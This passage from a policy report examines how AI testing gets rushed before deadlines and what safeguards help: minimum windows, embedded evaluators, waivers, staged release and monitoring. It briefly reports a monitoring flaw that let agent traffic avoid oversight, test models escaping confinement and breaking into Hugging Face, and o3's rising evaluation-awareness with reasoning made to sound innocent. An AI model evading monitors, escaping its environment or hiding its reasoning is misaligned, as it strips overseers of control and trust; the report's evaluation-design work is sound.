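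Charnock and colleagues based the figure of twenty working days on the code, earlier research and discussions with experts. They did not measure how many faults testers find in ten days and in twenty, so the figure is an informed judgment. It would still be a large improvement on past practice, since only one of the six tests with published times described earlier, METR's four weeks with GPT-5, lasted that long. The voluntary American framework sets a maximum of 30 calendar days, only two days more than the European minimum.

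A longer test takes up more of the developer's staff time and may delay the release. The model may also change so much during the four weeks that the testers' version no longer resembles the product. Charnock and colleagues suggest that deeper access can partly make up for a shorter test. For example, testers who can see the probabilities behind an answer need fewer repeated runs to estimate how often the model will give it. Some hidden faults are also very hard to find without access to the model's internal workings, however long the test lasts. But testers with little time can't make much use of extra documents.

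A developer could meet a minimum testing period but still weaken the test by supplying an early version, limiting how fast testers can use it, or paying for only two people. To prevent this, the rule would have to count only days when testers have a working final version, and set a minimum level of staffing and computing power. Developers can also come to treat the minimum as the standard length. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have given outside testers more than 20 business days.

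Anthropic is trying a different kind of minimum. At the end of November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which Amodei describes as an experiment. The wait applies only to this use inside the company and does not delay the public release. The commitment does not require anyone to test the model during the wait, but testing in those two weeks would not delay the research, which is already on hold.

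Anthropic's 14-day wait is ten business days, half the European minimum for outside tests. Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the longer period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He calculates that the waits would gain only 84 days if AI becomes uncontrollable after six more generations of models. He thinks Anthropic should adopt longer pauses without waiting for its competitors.

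These estimates concern the pace of AI development, so they don't show whether two weeks is long enough to find serious faults. Anthropic could help answer that question by publishing what its testers find during each wait and on which day they find it.

### Spread decisions out and review the rushed ones again

Even a generous minimum does not help much if reviewers leave most of their decisions to the last few days. Cohen and colleagues, who found the December surge in drug approvals, suggest two remedies. A regulator could limit each month's approvals to twice the average of the previous 11 months. Or it could put drugs approved just before a month's end, the year's end or a long holiday in a "holding tank" and review them again before they go on sale. A drug approved in late December would get its second review in early January.

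By the paper's own figures, the limit would do little in the United States. December has about 15.1% of American approvals, just under the typical limit of about 15.4%, which is twice the average for the other months. In the international sample, December has 21.1% of approvals and the limit would be about 14.4%, so roughly a third of the December approvals would have to wait. A regulator could also comply by hurrying more drugs through in November.

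The second review addresses hasty decisions more directly, and it affects only drugs approved at the busiest times. Officials may be reluctant to reverse a decision they made two weeks earlier, so different reviewers should conduct it. Cohen and colleagues present both ideas as cheap and imperfect, and no trial has tested either one.

A government AI institute could adopt the second review more easily than the monthly limit, because developers choose when to launch their models. If testers finish a report in the last two days of a window, colleagues who did not work on it could check it a week later. The check would have to happen while only a small group of users had the model, or any correction might come too late to affect the release.

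### Give testers standing access and prepared tools

Some of the work in a testing window doesn't need the final model. If testers have a permanent arrangement with the developer, they can sign agreements, arrange access to computers and build tools in advance. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators go further. They have access to the company's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's, and usually work in its offices. Nuclear power has long used a similar arrangement. Charnock and colleagues note that the American regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every plant.

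METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. Changing a single setting could let an agent's traffic avoid monitoring almost entirely. METR said this flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

That July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigated an incident at OpenAI in which models under test had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators planned two days on site and needed six. They had about 1,300 records of the agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, and their AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000. They could not question the model involved. OpenAI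 agreed to the extra visits, but if it had refused, the investigators would have had to finish with questions unresolved.

Standing access can also reveal changes that a test of the finished model would miss. During training of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to more than 20%. Other worrying behaviour may increase during training and then become hidden as the model learns to make its reasoning sound more innocent. Evaluators can examine saved versions while training continues, so this work need not delay the release.

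The largest companies adopted the idea quickly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had started work on these terms and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings.

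In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. Several researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the investigations but concludes that the pilot does not give the evaluators the access Altman promised.

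Kalkar and colleagues object to the arrangement itself, because developers still largely control what outsiders assess, who does the work, who pays, what the public sees and how it is interpreted. The companies have conceded part of this. Anthropic, which is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for the evaluators' access or reports. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic has also said that pooled or government funding would be better.

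A developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, and is most likely to want to when evaluators find something that could delay a launch. Evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for years may also become reluctant to criticise them. Rotating the evaluators would reduce this risk, though each newcomer would need time to learn the company's systems. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes embedded evaluators. A legal right of access would answer much of the objection from Kalkar and colleagues if the law also covered funding and publication.

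To test a model before a fixed date, evaluators would need agreements and working tools before the testing period begins, and enough staff to examine the final version as well as earlier ones. Permanent access to early versions can't replace testing the final model, because it may behave differently.

### Let testers report to someone who does not own the date

A tester whose manager has promised a launch date has good reason to play down bad news. At HealthCare.gov, some warnings reached senior officials, but the head of the agency had already promised the date to Congress. In the Phoenix project, the executives in charge of the launch told the deputy minister that everything was ready. If the testers had sent a report directly to the deputy minister, he or she could have learned about the failed tests.

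The US weapons test office can report its findings to Congress, but an independent report doesn't guarantee a delay. The Pentagon fielded a missile defence that the office had judged unready. A government can also weaken testers without removing their right to report, as the Pentagon did in 2025 when it cut the office's staff.

Charnock and colleagues recommend requiring a senior employee responsible for safety to respond to the findings of embedded assessments. Serious or unresolved problems should go to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, evaluators should take particularly serious problems to a government body if the company's oversight has failed. The evaluators should control the text of their public reports. The company could remove sensitive details, but the evaluators would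 tell readers if the missing details affected the conclusions.

These recipients are suitable when a company sets the deadline, unless its board is equally committed to it. They are less suitable for a political deadline, because the government sets the date. If a minister has promised an AI system by June, the testers should be able to report to the legislature or its audit office. They would also need a budget that the minister can't cut in response, and permission to publish at least that tests remain unfinished.

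### Thirty days, then ten

The following example uses invented figures to show how a shorter window affects a complete plan. An outside team receives a final model and can do 2,000 automated runs a day, as in the earlier examples. It finds one serious fault, which the developer needs four days to repair.

| Stage | 30-day plan | Ten-day plan |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation: check the version and documents, connect the tools | 3 days | 1 day |
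| Broad testing: automated runs across all the main risks | 7 days | 4 days |
| Deep testing: expert attacks, new tools and long tasks | 8 days | 3 days, on one risk, with existing tools |
| Repair by the developer | 4 days | None |
| Retest of the repaired model | 5 days | None |
| Report | 3 days | 2 days |

The cut reduces broad testing the least, from 14,000 runs to 8,000, so the chance of seeing a fault that appears once in 10,000 runs falls from 75% to 55%. The team loses most of the deep testing and has no time for the repair and retest, which alone would take nine days.

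It could instead keep the repair and still finish in ten days, with one day for preparation, three for broad testing, four for the repair, one for the retest and one for the report. The experts would then have no time for deep testing, and a single day of retesting would support only a weak claim about the repaired model.

With the ten-day plan in the table, the team has to give up several statements that it could have made after thirty days:

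| Possible statement | After 30 days | After ten days |
|---|---|---|
| "The repair worked on the inputs that caused the fault" | Yes, if they no longer cause it | No |
| "We tested the version that the public will get" | Yes, if the developer changes nothing after the repair | Only if the developer releases the model with the fault |
| "In automated tests, the released version probably fails less than once in 3,333 runs" | Yes, if all 10,000 retest runs are clean | No |
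| "Experts with tools built for this model could not make it do serious harm" | Yes, for the risks they examined, if they repeat their main attacks after the repair | No |
| "An agent using this model kept to its instructions for a week" | Yes, but only before the repair | No |

The longer plan also has the weakness in the last row, and an honest report would disclose that a five-day retest can't include a week-long task.

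If the developer repairs the fault after the ten days, the public gets a version that no outsider has tested. The safeguards could reduce this problem. Standing access would eliminate the day of preparation and give the experts better tools for their three days. Stopping the clock for the repair and allowing five days for the retest would add nine days to the schedule. If the date can't move and the fault appears only when the model has internet access, the developer could release the model without that access and restore it after the retest.

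## Safeguards on the decision and on use after release

When the deadline arrives before the tests are finished and nobody will move it, the official in charge can still record what is missing, release the system to fewer people, and make the approval expire unless someone finishes the tests.

### A usable waiver

Someone who reads a waiver six months later should be able to tell which test is missing, what could go wrong, who accepted that risk, what limits apply and when the permission ends. The HealthCare.gov security memo covered most of this.

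Suppose a benefits office has to open an AI assistant on 1 June and has tested it in English and Spanish but not in Vietnamese. The obvious answer is to leave Vietnamese out. If that would also do harm, the office could write something like this:

| Entry | Text |
|---|---|
| System | Benefits assistant, version 2.3, opening on 1 June |
| Missing test | Accuracy in Vietnamese: 600 questions, with two fluent caseworkers marking the answers. We have run none, because the translated rules arrived on 24 May. |
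| Known results | English: 4 seriously wrong answers in 600. Spanish: 5 in 600. |
| Risk | The assistant may tell people that they don't qualify when they do. We don't know how often. We expect 50 questions a day in Vietnamese. |
| Why we are not leaving Vietnamese out | Callers wait three weeks for an interpreter, and some would miss the filing date. |
| Limits | A fluent caseworker checks every Vietnamese answer before the claimant sees it. The assistant cannot refuse or close a claim. |
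| Tester's advice | The head of testing advised against opening in Vietnamese. |
| Accepted by | The director of claims, who has the authority to postpone the opening. Signed 29 May. |
| Expiry | 31 July. Vietnamese switches off that day unless the assistant has passed the test, with at most 6 seriously wrong answers in 600. |

The director doesn't know the error rate but can estimate the harm at different possible rates. In 60 days the assistant would draft about 3,000 answers in Vietnamese. If 2% were seriously wrong, caseworkers who caught nine in ten of those 60 errors would let six through. If 10% were seriously wrong, they would let 30 through. At four minutes an answer, checking would take more than three hours a day, so the limit works only if the office can spare someone to do it. The pass mark is reasonably strict, since an assistant that gets 2% of answers seriously wrong has only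 about a 5% chance of passing, while one as good as the English version appears to be has an 89% chance.

The tester's advice has its own line so that nobody can mistake it for approval. The person who accepts the risk also needs the power to postpone the release. In AI companies it is often hard to tell who this person is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the documents in which twelve companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero.

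Outside testers can report what was left untested and why it matters, even when they have no say in the release. After testing a successor to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for biological risks, SecureBio reported that it had not systematically tried to break the safeguards, and that "we are uncertain if the safeguards are robust to circumvention".

### The STREAM standard

Developers publish reports on their frontier models, but each decides what to include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common standard for these reports, developed in consultation with 23 experts. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. STREAM grades the reporting, not the quality of the tests. A developer may leave out sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body and publishes that body's statement.

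One criterion asks how long the relevant teams had to consider the results before release. It and several others could help a reader spot a hurried test:

| Subject | Minimum credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Time to consider the results | Some statement about it | A rough figure, such as dates, days or staff time |
| Attempts to get past safeguards | Whether testers made any | How thorough they were, for example in time spent, or why there were none |
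| Elicitation | A list of methods | A detailed account, with the limits on computing |
| Statistical uncertainty | A margin of error | Also the number of runs |
| Evidence that would have changed the conclusion | What it would have been | Also whether the developer had committed to it beforehand |

In the sample text for the time criterion, a company finishes its tests by 23 December, its team discusses them from 1 to 15 January, and it releases the model on 25 January. McCaslin and colleagues regard a gap of only hours or days as a sign of hurried risk management, and they note that such gaps have occurred. But a developer that honestly reported a gap of four hours would still get full credit. The criterion also covers only the time after testing, so a developer could cut its tests from four weeks to one, discuss the results for two weeks and report only the two weeks.

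*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 criteria, at least one report fully met eight, and at least one partly met another eight. No report met the other seven. For any single benchmark, the Claude report fully or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and the Gemini report at most five of 19. None of the three described elicitation in full or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusions. The paper does not discuss the time criterion separately, so these totals don't show how often developers disclose it.

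All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed. Reporting may have improved since, but the study shows why small details matter. The easier version of a virology test hid the progress o3 had made over its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% when each question had one correct choice. When the test's creators later used a harder version, in which the model had to pick out every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

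### What California and Illinois require

Two state laws make some of this reporting compulsory. California's SB 53 (now *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time they release a model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They do not have to disclose how long testing took, how many runs it included, or which planned tests they dropped.

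The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Stelling and colleagues report a maximum fine of $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut it from $10 million, according to the California Assembly.

A shortened test therefore breaks California's law mainly if the developer promised a longer one or misled people about its testing. Few promises are that specific. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve frameworks, and the median score was 18% and the highest 34%. On important steps such as pausing development, most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that promises appropriate testing can argue that one week was appropriate. The scores measure written commitments, though, and a company may do more than it has promised.

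Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. It is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, the audits start a year later, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Developers must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

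The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to unredacted documents and requires them to describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, which include following the framework. If a developer promised four weeks of testing but logged only one, an auditor who saw both records would have to report the discrepancy. But vague promises are as hard to audit as to enforce, and the audit comes late. If a developer released a model in February after a hurried test, the public might not read about the test until the following January, when a newer model could already have replaced the one tested.

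*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. It concludes that the state still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. A modest amendment to either law would show when testing had been cut short, by having developers report when testers received the final version, when testing ended, and which planned tests were not completed.

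Neither law would help the benefits office's claimants, because both are about catastrophic risks from frontier models. The Illinois text defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

### Releasing in stages

An agency can limit the harm directly by starting with few users and limited powers. The benefits office might plan its English service like this:

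| Stage | Users | What the assistant may do | Go on if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 caseworkers | Draft answers for them to check | At most 6 of 600 drafts are seriously wrong | More than 6 are |
| 2 | Claimants at one office | Answer questions, while staff handle every claim | At most 6 of 600 randomly chosen answers are seriously wrong | More than 6 are, or someone loses a payment because of an answer |
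| 3 | All claimants | Also fill in forms | (last stage) | The same as in stage 2, with a new sample each month |

As with any exit criteria, the office should choose these numbers before the first stage. It should also rehearse the withdrawal by switching the assistant off on a working day. If the assistant answers 1,000 questions a day and the telephone line can take only 200 calls, a withdrawal leaves 800 questions a day unanswered. Managers who discover this during a real failure will be tempted to leave the assistant on.

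Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages in spring 2026. The model was unusually good at finding security holes in software, and on 7 April the company offered it only to a restricted set of partners (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75 (14%). Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

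On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements first. The company withheld the model from the public because it did not yet have strong enough safeguards against misuse, and knew of no other developer that did.

Anthropic learned from the first stage how slowly people repair flaws once a model has found them, which a laboratory test could not have shown. The 14% was an early figure, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but it was still a reason to widen access gradually.

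The limits on access also failed to keep out a handful of people in a private online forum, who got into the model on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Even with perfect security, vetted partners' use of a model reveals little about what attackers would do with it. Neither announcement gave a measurable standard for the safeguards, so outsiders had nothing to check a later public release against.

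Anthropic chose its own timing. An agency with a delivery date has less freedom, but it can ask whoever set the date to count the first stage as meeting the deadline.

### Approval that lapses

A stage can also end on a fixed day unless someone completes the missing test. The end should be automatic because follow-up tests can easily run late, as many confirmatory drug studies did. The system then switches off unless an official acts to keep it on, so delay doesn't keep it running.

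A time-limited testing waiver is weakest at renewal, so an agency could allow one renewal at most, require a test result instead of a progress report, and give the decision to someone other than the person who signed the waiver. It also helps if only the untested part of the system is switched off when the waiver expires. Everyone involved would expect an extension if the alternative were switching off a whole benefits service, because that would hurt thousands of people. The agency could more believably threaten to switch off only the answers in Vietnamese, as long as the office has kept its interpreters.

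Approvals for AI should expire even when all the tests are complete, because people often find ways to get more out of a model after its release. STREAM asks developers to predict such gains over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if they will publish the model's weights. A one-year approval based on a six-month prediction would run six months past the period the prediction covers. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous outside assessment of the AI systems that developers use internally, with public reports at least every quarter. The release of each report would be a natural time to renew or end a permission.

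### What monitoring can catch

Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* argues that one check in a laboratory is not enough. It quotes the US testing institute CAISI, which has called monitoring after release "a crucial practice".

Monitoring works best on common faults that reviewers can recognise. Suppose people use a system a million times a day and staff read a random 1% of the records. A fault that appears once in 10,000 uses would occur 100 times a day, and staff would have a 95% chance of reading a record of it within three days. A fault that appears once in ten million uses would occur every ten days on average, and staff would read a record of it about once in 1,000 days.

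Software that reads every record does not guarantee that anyone stops the harm. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to check whether monitors cover the important activity and reliably flag harmful behaviour, and whether staff respond properly. If a company's monitors cover 90% of the activity and flag 80% of the harm there, and staff act in time on 70% of the flags, the company stops only about half of the harm.

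Some harm does not appear in the records. To find claimants whom the assistant wrongly turned away, the benefits office would have to ask caseworkers to decide a random sample of cases again. A developer cannot see what someone does with dangerous instructions after copying them, or how people use an open-weight model on their own computers.

Legal duties to report incidents have a similar limit, because the reports usually come after serious harm has occurred, though they may help prevent a repeat. The Senate's text of the Illinois law gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or other serious harm. California's legislators likewise narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm.

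### Whether waivers encourage skipped tests

Signing a waiver takes an hour, while the test it excuses may take three weeks. Once one project has met its launch date with a waiver, the next manager may plan on getting one too. Promises to monitor a system after release can also lead managers to plan on skipping tests, because they can say that monitoring will catch whatever a missing test would have found.

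How serious this is depends on what the official would have done without a waiver. If the official might have postponed the release, the waiver may have prevented that and left the public worse off. If the date was never going to move, the waiver at least discloses gaps that would otherwise have gone unreported. With Canada's Phoenix pay system, the executives' superiors would at least have learned from a waiver what was missing.

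It would be better to make waivers easy to write but inconvenient to rely on than to make them very hard to get. When they are very hard to get, officials can relabel a system to avoid needing one, as some agencies did under the US budget-office memos. The specimen waiver is inconvenient because it takes up three hours of a fluent caseworker's time each day until the office finishes the test. The office can add pressure by announcing that it has opened in two languages, with a third under waiver, so that its managers get full credit only when they complete the test.

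A legislature can check whether waivers are becoming routine if agencies publish them. An increase from two waivers among 40 launches one year to 20 waivers the next would be a clear warning. Public records of changes to companies' safety commitments would also help, since Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs over time without a clear justification.

### When to postpone

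Limits and monitoring are of little use if the first failure is catastrophic or permanent. Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible harm leaves little opportunity to learn from mistakes. They think companies should commit to pausing when they cannot achieve the controls a risk requires.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden ability that would cause 100,000 units of harm. A four-week test would find it 80% of the time, and each week of delay causes a loss of 50 units. Waiting prevents 800 units of harm on average and causes a loss of 200, so the developer should wait. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and could prevent 90% of the harm through monitoring and withdrawal, waiting prevents only 80 units, and a limited release is the better choice. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, so waiting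 is again the better choice.

Postponement is the only adequate safeguard when the missing test concerns severe, irreversible harm that limits on who can use the system or what it can do would not reliably prevent. Publishing the weights of a highly capable model should therefore be postponed if nobody has tested whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. A benefits assistant need not be postponed because one of its languages is untested, provided caseworkers check the answers. Postponement is also the only adequate safeguard when a failure would be that serious and the limits themselves, such as an off switch, are untested.

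Holding a model back gains only limited time. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. This is a reason to use the delay to repair weaknesses that a hurried release would have exposed sooner. A developer that has promised to publish a model's weights by a certain date could instead let people use the model on the developer's own computers from that date, and publish the weights once the tests are complete.
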